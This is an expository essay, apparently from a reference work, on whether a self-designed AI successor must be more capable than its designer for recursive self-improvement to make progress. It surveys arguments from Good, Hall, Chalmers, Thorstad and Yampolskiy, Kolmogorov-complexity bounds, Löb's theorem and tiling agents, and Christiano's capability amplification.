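# Whether a self-designed successor must be more capable than its designer for self-improvement to make progress

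## The claim that an equal successor brings no gain

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better AI system, which then helps to build a better one still. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord, who worked through the mathematics of such explosions in 2026, points out that the designing has to repeat, a step Good left implicit. The first machine creates a second and the second creates a third, each better at AI research than the one before.

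Good's machine designs better than the people who built it. Since people managed to design the machine, there is some reason to expect that it could design something better than itself. The case looks different for a system that designs only about as well as its makers did, if the best thing it can make is another system like itself.

The engineer J. Storrs Hall took up this case. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, supposes that human beings, given long enough, can create an artificial mind equal to a human one. That mind could then create another of the same level. Hall's observation is that there is "no logical implication" from this to improvement without limit, for the machine or for the human. Human intelligence might be good enough to reproduce itself in software and still fall short of the level at which a mind can go on improving indefinitely. (Hall ends up thinking that a community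 of such minds does reach that level.)

This is the modest claim that building an equal doesn't guarantee unlimited improvement, though it may still bring some. The no-gain argument is a related but much stronger claim, that a system able to build only its equal makes no progress by building it.

### The premises

Call any system that builds or modifies another system, or itself, a designer. Its successor is whatever results, whether a new system or a changed version of the old one. The argument then runs:

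1. A designer can build at most its equal (the ceiling premise).
2. Progress means a rise in capability (the progress premise).
3. So a designer makes no progress by building successors.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. If c(n) is the capability of the nth system in a line of successors, the ceiling premise is that c(n+1) ≤ c(n) for every n, and the progress premise is that a step counts as progress only if c(n+1) > c(n). No step can meet both conditions, and even after a thousand steps, capability is no higher than c(0), where the line began.

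Capability here means which tasks one running instance of a system can do, and how well, given a fixed amount of time and computation. The ceiling premise is therefore more demanding than it first looks, because a designer may spend far longer building a successor than any test allows for a single problem. Suppose a system gets an hour per problem and spends a year on its successor. According to the ceiling premise, the successor still does no better in an hour than the designer does, however well the designer used the year.

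Versions of the premise differ in whom they cover. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), defended a closely related claim as an empirical fact: out of billions of human brains, none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. His claim concerns a single brain working alone over one lifetime, so it does not settle what a group could do.

The progress premise leaves out at least three things that a successor might change, though it looks like a definition. One is efficiency, meaning how little computation a system needs to do a given task equally well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines progress in algorithms in nearly the same way. Its example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The computation needed to train a model to AlexNet's level on the same test has since fallen about threefold a year.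 A model trained today can equal AlexNet on that test with a tiny fraction of the training computation.

An equally capable successor can also differ from its designer in speed, meaning how much clock time a task takes, and in the number of copies that run at once. Genewein and colleagues list processing speed and copying as separate advantages of digital minds over biological ones, and they note that a copy can carry over the original's memory as well as its code. An equal of a digital mind is therefore easy to produce, unlike an equal of a person.

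These quantities affect one another. If each instance needs half the computation, the same hardware can run twice as many. Greater efficiency can also increase capability. If a successor solves a problem with half its computation budget and can use the other half to improve its answer, it is more capable at that budget. It counts as more efficient but no more capable only if the leftover computation would not improve its answer. Faster hardware does not increase capability in this way, because with the same computation budget the machine does the same amount of work, only sooner.

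How strictly to hold to the progress premise depends partly on the question being asked. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), preferred a broader question: how a cognitive system's power grows with more resources and further optimization. He treated recursive self-improvement as only one input to that question. On this view, extra copies and extra speed should at least be counted.

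### Four successors compared

Four simple cases show where the premises bite. The hardware in each is whatever the case requires, and "able" refers to a single instance.

| Successor | Capability of one instance | Speed | Instances running | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical replacement, after which the designer stops | Same | Same | One | Nothing |
| Identical copy, running alongside the designer | Same | Same | Two | Two pieces of work can go on at once, for twice the computation |
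| Equally able replacement, twice as fast | Same | Double | One | Each task takes half the time |
| Abler replacement | Higher | Same | One | New tasks come within reach, or results get better |

The no-gain argument gets its force from the case where the successor is identical to its designer. There, the designer has spent effort and ends up with exactly what it had before.

The extra copy and the faster replacement both double a day's output when the work consists of separate jobs. When each step of a job needs the result of the step before it, a second worker has nothing to do, but the faster worker still finishes in half the time. The faster successor may also shorten the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once round the loop from designer to working successor, but only to the extent that the designer's own thinking is the bottleneck. If a training run takes three months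 on a given cluster, a faster designer doesn't shorten it.

The ceiling premise rules out only one of the four, the more capable replacement. The copy and the faster system are compatible with it, so the argument against them rests on the progress premise alone.

Hall projected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same cost would work a thousand times as fast as a person. It could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall found it hard not to consider such a mind more powerful than a human one, but still distinguished speed from the limits of learning, because making a computer faster does not change the set of things it can compute. Near the end of the paper, Hall wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 "would simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or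 200 would improve itself at an exponential rate. An AI might therefore get more done without becoming better at improving itself.

### Delegation and direct self-improvement

Delegation, one of two ways an agent can use an equal, means handing part of a task to another agent and using what it returns. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, and *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes delegation in systems built on them as passing subtasks to independent instances and getting back condensed results. The delegating agent has to judge when to delegate, how to divide the task, what background to provide and how to combine the results. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a stricter definition that also requires a transfer of authority and responsibility and normally excludes tasks simple enough for a subroutine. The looser definition is enough for the question of equal successors.

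Direct self-improvement means changing oneself, or building a replacement, so that later tasks are done better or with fewer resources. Ord likewise includes both systems that edit their own files and systems that build entirely new ones.

Delegation and self-improvement differ in how long the benefit lasts. Suppose an agent has to find a fault in a large program. It could give each of ten copies a tenth of the files and have the answer by noon, but the next fault would take just as much work. If it spent the morning rewriting its own search tool instead, it would not find the fault until evening, but it would find every later fault in half the time.

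Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI, draw the line in the same place and put it in a formula:

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)]

X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback on how well it works, and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. If X is an answer to the current problem, the formula describes only the revision of that answer. If X is the model or the scaffold (the code around a model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and control flow), the change carries over to later tasks. X can also be the improver itself. Keeping the product of a task, such as a corrected report, counts as self-improvement only if the correction also changed something the system will use again.

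Equal copies are of interest largely because a designer can delegate to them parts of the work of building a successor. Ten copies might test ten changes to the design in the time one would need to test a single change. Although each copy is only as capable as the designer, their results could contribute to a lasting change. Under the ceiling premise, however, no such change could produce a more capable system.

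### Recursive gain

A lasting improvement may still leave the next one just as hard to make. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's early writings already defined recursive self-improvement as requiring growth in the system's capacity to improve, not only in its performance on tasks. In *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Sunehag (2026) turns this requirement into a measurable quantity called recursive gain.

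The measure counts work, such as steps of computation. Let w(A, g) be the least work that system A needs to produce an improvement of size g over itself, with a fixed limit on outside information. A designer D and its successor S show positive recursive gain when two conditions hold. D must have helped to produce S, in the sense that altering some part of D would have altered how S came about. And the successor must find improvement easier, so that

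w(S, g) < w(D, g),

or else it must reach a larger improvement that the designer could not reach with the same work and information. Sunehag reserves the term recursive improvement for a chain of systems in which every successor meets this test against its own producer, under one fixed method of evaluation.

Improvement has to be measured relative to the system that makes it. Suppose a designer scores 50 on some test and needs 100 hours of computation to build a successor that scores 60, and suppose that ten points is a comparable improvement at each stage. If the successor can build a system that scores 70 in 80 hours, there is recursive gain. If it needs 130 hours, there is no recursive gain, even though it is more capable than its designer. If both systems had aimed for 70, the successor might have seemed better at making improvements only because it started closer.

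The saving is also limited. If a designer needs w steps for an improvement of a given size, and each successor saves at least one step, the work can fall at most w − 1 times. Any further gain must come from larger improvements or a change in the information allowed.

The four successors differ by this measure. An identical replacement has no recursive gain because it needs the same amount of work as before. Two copies may finish sooner, but if the pair counts as one system, the total includes the computation of both and the work of coordinating them. Sunehag notes that a collective can outperform its members and still use more total work than a single system with their combined resources. Faster hardware does not change the number of steps, but it can make the next system arrive sooner, so AI progress could accelerate even while comparable improvements took more and more work. A successor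 that is more efficient but no more capable than its designer shows recursive gain if the saving extends to the work of design.

Whether an equal successor can bring a gain depends on what "equal" means. Designing AI systems is one task among many, and a successor could be better at it without being more capable overall. For example, it might test proposed changes more carefully than its designer did, but do only as well or slightly worse on other tasks. Two systems with the same average score can therefore differ in design skill, which is the one that matters for the next generation. If "equal" means equal on every task, including design, the only recursive gain possible is a saving in work.

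A successor may also write better code or answer more questions, yet be no better at producing successors. Liu and colleagues warn that many systems produce a string of stronger agents under a fixed improvement procedure, so one cannot tell from rising scores whether the procedure has improved. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly cautions that the best agent today may not have the strongest descendants, which matters when choosing which agent to build on. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) accordingly sets up separate tests for whether a system acts better and whether its new procedure teaches better. By contrast, *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which describes a coding agent that edits its own code, treats self-improvement as a coding task, so a higher coding score would also indicate a greater capacity for self-improvement.

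The evidence on the no-gain argument can likewise be grouped by the premise it tests. Philosophical arguments and theorems about what a designer can build bear on the ceiling premise. So do experiments that train a model on its own output, since they can show whether the trained successor outperforms the model that produced the data. The theory of delegation and experiments with agents that delegate to copies of themselves bear only on the progress premise, by showing how much equal agents can add without any one of them becoming more capable. Growth models with cheaper successors do the same over many generations. Experiments in which agents rewrite or build other agents bear on both premises. A more capable successor is evidence against the ceiling, and comparing the old and new improvers from a common starting point can detect recursive gain. The development records of AI companies also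 bear on both premises, but less clearly, because people and machines share the design work.

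## Arguments and theorems about what a designer can build

Philosophers who write about self-improving machines have mostly argued over whether a long series of designers could keep building successors more capable than themselves. The ceiling premise, that a designer can build at most its equal, would prevent any such series from starting. Their arguments are therefore relevant to the premise, though few of these philosophers had it in mind.

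### Chalmers's induction

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning about ultraintelligent machines into a proof by induction. AI(1) is the first machine more intelligent than any human, AI(0) is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. At every later step, AI(n+1) is a system that AI(n) creates and that exceeds its creator by at least δ. The argument then runs:

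1. If a machine more intelligent than any human exists, then AI(1) exists.
2. For every n > 0, if AI(n) exists, then AI(n+1) will exist, absent defeaters.
3. If the line never ends, it will eventually contain a superintelligence, a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So once a machine more intelligent than any human exists, a superintelligence will follow, absent defeaters.

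A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to continue.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Chalmers supports this step with what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. AI(1) is more intelligent than AI(0), so the best system AI(1) can design is proportionately better than the best AI(0) can design. Because AI(0) could design AI(1), AI(1) can design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it designs.

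Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing that one can measure, so Chalmers also gives a version without it. Let G(x) be system x's score on any cognitive capacity, programming skill for instance, and let G′(x) be the highest score of any system that x could create. Growth then needs two conditions. The starting system must have a head start, in the sense that it can create something better than itself:

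G′(x) > G(x)

And design ability must keep pace with G in the systems that follow, which is the proportionality thesis again:

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b)

Suppose that people score 100 and the best machine they can build scores 110. The machine is 1.1 times as able as its makers, so the best system it can build scores at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. At that rate, the score grows a hundredfold by the 49th generation.

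In the same notation, the ceiling premise is that G′(x) ≤ G(x) for every x. It denies the head start but is compatible with the proportionality thesis, which implies only that one designer's existing advantage over another carries over to the systems they build. If every designer can build exactly its equal, a designer twice as able as another can build a system twice as good, as the thesis requires, but capability never increases from one generation to the next.

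Chalmers therefore needs a separate reason to expect a head start, and he finds it in the methods people might use to build a human-level machine. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary programming is probably extendible, since almost every program can be improved, and so are machine learning and artificial evolution. Brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain neuron by neuron, is not extendible, because once the simulation is accurate, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Emulation is thus a clear example of a method that can produce the designer's equal but nothing better. This limit applies only to the method, however, and Chalmers expects that emulated researchers, running on fast hardware or in large clusters, would help to find an extendible one.

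Some makers have also been less capable than what they made. Natural selection produced human intelligence without having any. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky dismisses the idea that a builder must by definition be as smart as what it builds, calling it the "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist" sophistry. A defender of the ceiling premise could answer that natural selection isn't a designer, but IBM's engineers were, and their chess computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which none of them could have done. Yudkowsky and Rogstad note in *Deep Blue* that later programs play much better chess with much less computing power. The ceiling premise is therefore false for single tasks. It might still hold for general capability or for skill at designing AI systems, since the machine those engineers spent years building could only play chess.

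Chalmers lists three "structural obstacles" that could stop the induction. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence. Higher levels might exist that people are unable to create, which he calls a failure of takeoff. Or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. (The total gain would then never exceed about 21%.) He adds that more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

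Chalmers uses "failure of takeoff" for the possibility that people cannot create minds more capable than their own, which is the ceiling premise applied to people. He thinks this has little initial plausibility, because although there may well be limits to the minds people can create, it would be odd if those limits lay exactly at the human level. He takes the possibility of diminishing returns more seriously.

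Theorems about computation have not ruled out a successor more capable than its designer either. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that no ordinary computer could create a machine of a higher computational class, meaning one that computes functions no ordinary computer can, and that this prevents machines from reaching superintelligence. The limit on computational class is real, but Chalmers argues in *The Singularity: A Reply* that intelligence is not measured by computational class. Mice, apes, average people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a system could improve enormously without leaving it.

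In the reply, Chalmers also reports a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. If people could train a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that proportionality holds for teaching, because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better, and because brains have limited capacity. Teachers do sometimes train better teachers than themselves, but no explosion has followed, which suggests that a designer can produce a more capable successor without each successor being able to do the same.

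### Thorstad's objection to proportionality

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) finds only one piece of evidence for the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's paper. Chalmers wrote that the relatively small difference between Alan Turing and an average human made a large difference to what they designed, "a computer and nothing of importance" respectively.

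Thorstad first objects that the example is local. It comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. The thesis has to hold through many rounds of improvement, and one favourable early case is little evidence about later rounds.

He also objects that the example switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate everything in terms of design ability, but then the example fails, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was probably not small.

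If Thorstad is right that design ability can vary independently of intelligence, an equally intelligent successor could be a better designer than the system that built it.

Thorstad argues from the record of research that returns diminish. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept doubling the capacity of its chips about every two years, but only by putting in far more labour and money, as its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

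The chess and Go results depend heavily on the scale. Elo ratings, which both games use, are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Steady growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. A chess rating also doesn't measure how well a program would design its successor, which is what the proportionality thesis is about. The fall in research productivity is better evidence because it concerns the work of making improvements.

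None of this supports the ceiling premise. Thorstad grants that the proportionality thesis may have held at some moments in the history of AI, and that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is arguing against growth that continues over several orders of magnitude. If successive systems improved by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, the gains would fall short of an explosion, but each designer would still have built something better than itself.

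### Chimpanzees and scientists

Some designers cannot build even their equals. Hall observes that chimpanzees will never create a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. Animals learn, but there is a clear limit to the concepts they can form. Hall extends the argument to people, who learn fast in childhood, in well-defined phases, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. On this argument, no known mind improves itself without limit, so anyone who thinks it possible needs to explain how it would work.

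AI research up to 2007 seemed to support this. Learning programs stopped improving at a disappointing level, and critics called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall's main examples are AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat that came closer than others to the kind of learning people wanted but then stopped making progress. Hall accepted that the experiments so far favoured the critics, but noted that they tested particular machines.

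The chimpanzee argument raises a problem for the no-gain argument, which assumes a designer that can build its equal. Building its equal would be an extraordinary feat for a chimpanzee, but a program can do it by copying its own file. A program's success at this is therefore almost no evidence of its skill at design, and gives no reason to think that it can't build something more capable than itself.

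Hall's argument on the other side compares individual scientists with the scientific community. A scientist has limited memory, learns slowly, ages and dies, but the community has none of these limits. Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. It has even overcome ideas that seem built into the human mind, such as the belief that the ground stands still. If people can build one machine of human-level intelligence, they can build many and have them work as a scientific community does. Hall found this the most compelling argument and concluded that unlimited self-improvement requires a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

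Equals working together can clearly exceed what any of them could do alone, since science has produced results that no one could have reached alone in a lifetime. But the ceiling premise concerns the capability of a single instance, and whether science has raised that depends on what counts as part of the instance. A good physics student today can solve in an hour problems that were beyond Newton. This breaks the ceiling if the student's education counts as part of the student, but not if only the inborn brain counts, because by that measure several centuries of science have made no one more capable.

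The educated student is the better comparison for software. A group of programs can store its findings in a successor's memory, scaffold or training data, so the successor starts work with them already in place. Each human generation has to spend twenty years or more relearning what earlier generations found out.

But Hall's argument relies on differences among scientists that identical copies would lack. Every learner has some bias, a tendency to favour certain kinds of explanation, and individuals often have the wrong one. Hall thinks a single mind, even with unlimited time, might become so set in its ways that it stopped making progress. A community can try many biases until one fits, and it often needs a maverick such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against geological orthodoxy. Identical copies of a program, given the same evidence, would tend to make the same mistake.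 To get the benefit Hall describes, a designer would have to make its copies differ, for instance by giving them different data or adding randomness to their choices.

A large population is not enough for indefinite improvement either. Hall puts the number of chimpanzees at about 100,000, and they have no science. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than those of modern humans, yet their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. Hall infers that a mind has to cross some threshold before a community of such minds can improve indefinitely, and he suggests that the average person may fall just short of it. He estimates roughly that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140 and that about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. An analogy with primates can't establish where the threshold lies for machines.

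"No evident ceiling" is a weak finding because science has existed for only a few centuries. The semiconductor researchers in Thorstad's example belonged to the same community, and each advance took them more work than the last. A group of equals might make slower progress every year even if there is no limit to what it can eventually discover.

Great speed and numbers might matter even if no individual mind improved. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as a human is beyond a dog, and close to superintelligence even with no better algorithms than ours. This is an argument against the progress premise, since no single mind inside such a being needs to be more capable than its builders.

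### The description-length bound

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text or program is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A closed, deterministic system can hardly increase its own Kolmogorov complexity, and some people have taken this as proof that such a system cannot improve itself.

Suppose program P(1) prints a successor P(2), which prints P(3), and so on, with no outside input and no randomness. Anyone can get P(n) by running P(1), then running each new program in turn, and stopping when the nth is printed. A complete recipe for P(n) therefore needs only the text of P(1), the number n, and a fixed routine for running and counting.

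In binary, n takes up about log2 n bits. The recipe also has to show where n ends and the next part begins. One can do this by first stating how many digits n has, which takes about log2 log2 n bits, and writing each of those bits twice so that an unequal pair can mark the end. This gives

K(P(n)) ≤ K(P(1)) + log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n + c

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on n. For the millionth generation, log2 n is about 19.9 and 2 log2 log2 n is about 8.6. After a million rounds of self-modification, the shortest description has grown by less than 30 bits plus the constant. After a billion rounds, it has grown by less than 40.

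Yudkowsky states the result without the logarithms, as the claim that no closed system can increase in Kolmogorov complexity. The logarithmic terms are only the extra bits needed to specify one generation, so a description of the whole line of successors doesn't need them.

The programmer Matt Mahoney did much to bring the bound into discussions of self-improvement. In the online discussion *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked for a model of recursive self-improvement ("RSI") in which agents take in no outside information about how to improve and no external test selects among them. He later defined a self-improving program as one that prints a successor better at reaching a given goal, which in turn prints a better one. He proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*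 (2015), Roman Yampolskiy concludes from this proof that only "a very limited amount of knowledge gain" would be possible in practice.

That conclusion is correct if knowledge means information that nobody could have computed from the first program. But capability can still increase without such information, as the game of noughts and crosses shows.

Suppose a program, P(1), contains the rules of tic-tac-toe and a routine for looking ahead, and can examine 100 positions per move. More than 250,000 games are possible from an empty board, so P(1) cannot search them all to the end and sometimes blunders. If P(1) has unlimited time to build a successor, it can work through all 5,478 positions that can arise, find the best move in each, and print P(2), a table of those moves with an instruction to look them up. P(2) never blunders, and it uses less computation per move than P(1).

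P(2) is more capable than its designer with computation held fixed, as the definition of capability requires, so a closed, deterministic system has built something better than itself. P(2)'s file is much longer than P(1)'s, but its shortest description is barely longer, because anyone with P(1) can recompute the whole table. The rules of chess are also short, and a program that searched every line of play to the end would play perfectly, but no computer could finish the search. Systems that train on the results of their own partial searches apply the same principle on a larger scale.

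The example also answers an argument that Yampolskiy offers as a possible proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program cannot solve a problem, modifies itself and then solves it, the modification could count as part of the program's way of solving the problem, so the program was able to solve it all along. In Yampolskiy's informal version, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent "would already be as capable as that new agent". The argument works only if "can solve" means "can solve given unlimited time". P(1) plays as well as P(2) given unlimited time, but not when both are limited to 100 positions per move. Anyone who prefers the unlimited sense can keep the ceiling premise, but then has to classify every gain like P(2)'s as only a gain in speed.

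The complexity bound does limit a closed line of successors, because a program cannot decide, for all programs much longer than its own shortest description, whether they will eventually stop or run forever. But this limit is far beyond practical reach. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a machine with 500 internal states could solve the problem for all machines with up to 50. Greater complexity also doesn't guarantee greater ability. A long string of random bits is as complex as any string of its length can be, and adding one to a program would make the program more complex without making it better at anything.

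Real AI systems are not closed, because they take in training data, experimental results and corrections from users. Each new bit can add a bit to the system's shortest description. A gigabyte of new data could add eight billion bits, whereas a million generations in isolation would add fewer than 30. Data and computation may also partly substitute for each other. Mahoney asked in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement* whether a simpler program could use brute-force computation to make up for having less knowledge.

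Outside help can improve a system while adding almost no information in Kolmogorov's sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that systems use to judge their own changes, from formal verifiers at the top to unaided self-assessment at the bottom. Researchers had demonstrated stronger self-improvement with higher-ranked signals. Yet a proof checker is a short program whose verdicts anyone could compute, so it adds almost nothing to a system's complexity, and it helps by reliably rejecting bad changes.

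Several of the other limits Yampolskiy collects apply to particular tasks or methods, not to designers in general. Checkers has a known optimal solution, so no successor, however intelligent, can improve on perfect play. A program that optimises other programs can optimise itself, but it might gain 20% in efficiency from the first pass, 3% from the second and soon nothing. A system might also be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. Chalmers had answered a similar worry by arguing that artificial evolution and machine learning don't require complete self-knowledge. P(1) didn't need complete self-knowledge to build P(2) either. Yampolskiy considers it unproven that recursive self-improvement is possible, and thinks current systems are very far from the physical limits of computation.

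### Löb's theorem and the problem of trust

A designer may be able to build a good successor without being able to tell that it is good. Rice's theorem, another of Yampolskiy's limits, rules out any general test for whether an arbitrary program has an interesting property such as intelligence. A designer can avoid this difficulty by considering only successors it built to be easy to check. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, takes a similar approach and rewrites itself only after finding a proof that the rewrite is an improvement.

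A different result, Löb's theorem, limits an agent that acts only on proof. Let T be the formal system in which the agent reasons, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. T can express statements about its own proofs, such as "T proves P". But T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for those statements P that it can already prove.

Let P be the false statement that 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem T would prove that 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove, for every statement, that if T proves the statement then it is true. A mathematician may have excellent reasons to trust T, but T cannot prove all of them.

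Suppose agent A(0) takes an action only if T proves the action is safe, and is considering building a successor, A(1), which would reason in T and follow the same rule.

1. A(0) cannot list everything that A(1) will do, because it wants a successor that can deal with situations it has not worked through itself.
2. It does know that A(1) will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
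3. To approve A(1), it has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", for every action that A(1) might take.
4. If T allowed that inference for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is safe, the disastrous ones included.

If T is of any use, it does not allow the inference, so A(0) has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as well as A(0) does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), call this the Löbian obstacle. They call agents "tiling" if they will approve the construction of highly similar agents, which then approve others like themselves, repeating like tiles on a floor.

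An agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own. Start with a basic system T(0), and let T(1) be T(0) plus the axiom that whatever T(0) proves is true. Let T(2) add the same axiom about T(1), and so on. An agent that reasons in T(100) can approve a successor that reasons in T(99), which can approve one that reasons in T(98). The hundredth successor reasons in T(0), the weakest system in the sequence, so it cannot approve another successor in this way.

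Each successor in this declining line could still do its job about as well as the one before, because T(99) and T(100) agree on practically all of the mathematics that an engineer would ever use. The line ends when a designer is no longer permitted to build a successor. The same difficulty arises if A(0) builds nothing and only considers whether to leave itself running overnight, since tomorrow's A(0) will also act on proofs that today's A(0) has not seen.

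Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought that they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle. One of these, parametric polymorphism, replaces the fixed level with an unspecified number κ. When a successor has proved a statement that mentions κ, its designer may accept the statement with κ − 1 in place of κ. All the agents can then share the same written axioms, because none of them names its own level. But the number drops by one each time an agent relies on another's proof, so the designer ends up with a slightly weaker guarantee than the successor had. The method also assumes strict proof, and extending it to agents that weigh probabilities, as any agent in the real world must, was much harder.

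An agent must trust its successor enough to hand over its work, but repairs that grant too much trust can lead to what Yampolskiy describes as the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants to make a change and can prove that its successor will make it if the agent doesn't. Making the change later is then as good as making it now, so the agent leaves it to the successor. Each successor reasons the same way, and no agent ever makes the change.

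A simpler repair is for the designer to keep the checker fixed. The checker requires a proof of safety before any action, but the system can rewrite the part that proposes actions without proving anything about those rewrites. A successor that proposes better plans, or finds proofs faster, is more capable than its designer even though it reasons from the same axioms. However, the system can never replace the checker with a better one.

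Critics of this research have questioned whether the obstacle matters in practice. Programmers routinely verify useful kinds of software, although no method could verify every possible program. Many designers also do without proof. Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, whose work Yampolskiy reviews, argue that a system has to learn to program itself by experiment because no other approach is tractable. Löb's theorem does not prevent a designer from relying on a long series of successful tests, though such a designer may be wrong.

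A program can thus be able to build an equal without having grounds to trust it. It can copy itself in a fraction of a second, or build a more capable successor, without proving anything about the result. But if it must first have a guarantee that covers decisions nobody has examined yet, it might not make even an exact copy. In noughts and crosses, P(1) could get even that guarantee, because it can check all the moves in P(2)'s table before handing over the game.

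## The theory of delegating work to equal copies

An exact copy of a program can do only what the original can do, but delegating work to it can still save time, just as two equally skilled bricklayers finish a wall sooner than one.

A hundred equal copies that each work for an hour put a hundred hours of thought into a problem. If the problem divides into parts, they can work on all the parts at once and finish in about an hour. Each copy also starts with an empty working memory, which helps language models because their answers become less reliable as the text in front of them grows. This is one reason why Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues give each agent only the information it needs for a single step in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Several copies can also attempt the same problem separately, so that the designer can check their answers or put them to a vote.

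An agent needs a second copy of itself only to work in parallel. With enough time and good notes, it could do alone everything else that delegation allows, taking one part of the work at a time and clearing its memory in between. Delegation doesn't make any single instance more capable, so the open question is how much more a designer can get done by running the same system many times.

### Capability amplification

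The AI researcher Paul Christiano took up this question in 2016. He wanted to specify good behaviour for AI systems more capable than people, and hoped to do it by combining many runs of a weak system into a stronger one. He called this capability amplification. In his notation, A is a policy, a rule that determines how a system responds to what it observes, and A⁺ is a stronger policy built from A.

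Christiano's example is the question of whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. Suppose A is a question-answering system that replies "I don't know". A person can ask A easier questions instead. A answers that solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water, and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or two kilograms of sugar. The person divides one figure by the other and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. A had all the necessary facts but did not combine them in a single run.

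Another copy of A could take the person's place if A can think of useful questions and compare two numbers. In the simplest of several such arrangements Christiano describes, one copy reads the problem and writes a hint for a second copy, which then answers. In a more elaborate one, a leader puts questions to other copies, which can create and question further copies of their own. With an external memory, the copies can work on more material than any of them could hold at once. Christiano supposes that A takes one second to run and that A⁺ may take a day, which is enough time for 86,400 runs of A in sequence and far more in parallel. A⁺ may therefore use much more computation than A.

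### Reachability and obstructions

One round of amplification may fall short of what a designer wants, so Christiano also defined what many rounds could reach. Let E be the set of policies that are cheap enough to run in practice, such as those that a ten-layer neural network can implement. Write B ⪰ C if B is at least as good as C in every situation likely to arise. Then C is reachable from A if

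A⁺ ⪰ C,

or if some policy B in E is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B. In other words, a chain of affordable policies leads from A to C, and each is no better than the amplified version of the one before it.

An obstruction divides E into a lower set L and an upper set H, such that amplifying a policy in L never produces anything as good as a policy in H. No such chain can therefore cross from L to H. If some policy is unreachable from A, putting A and everything reachable from A into L, and the rest into H, gives an obstruction.

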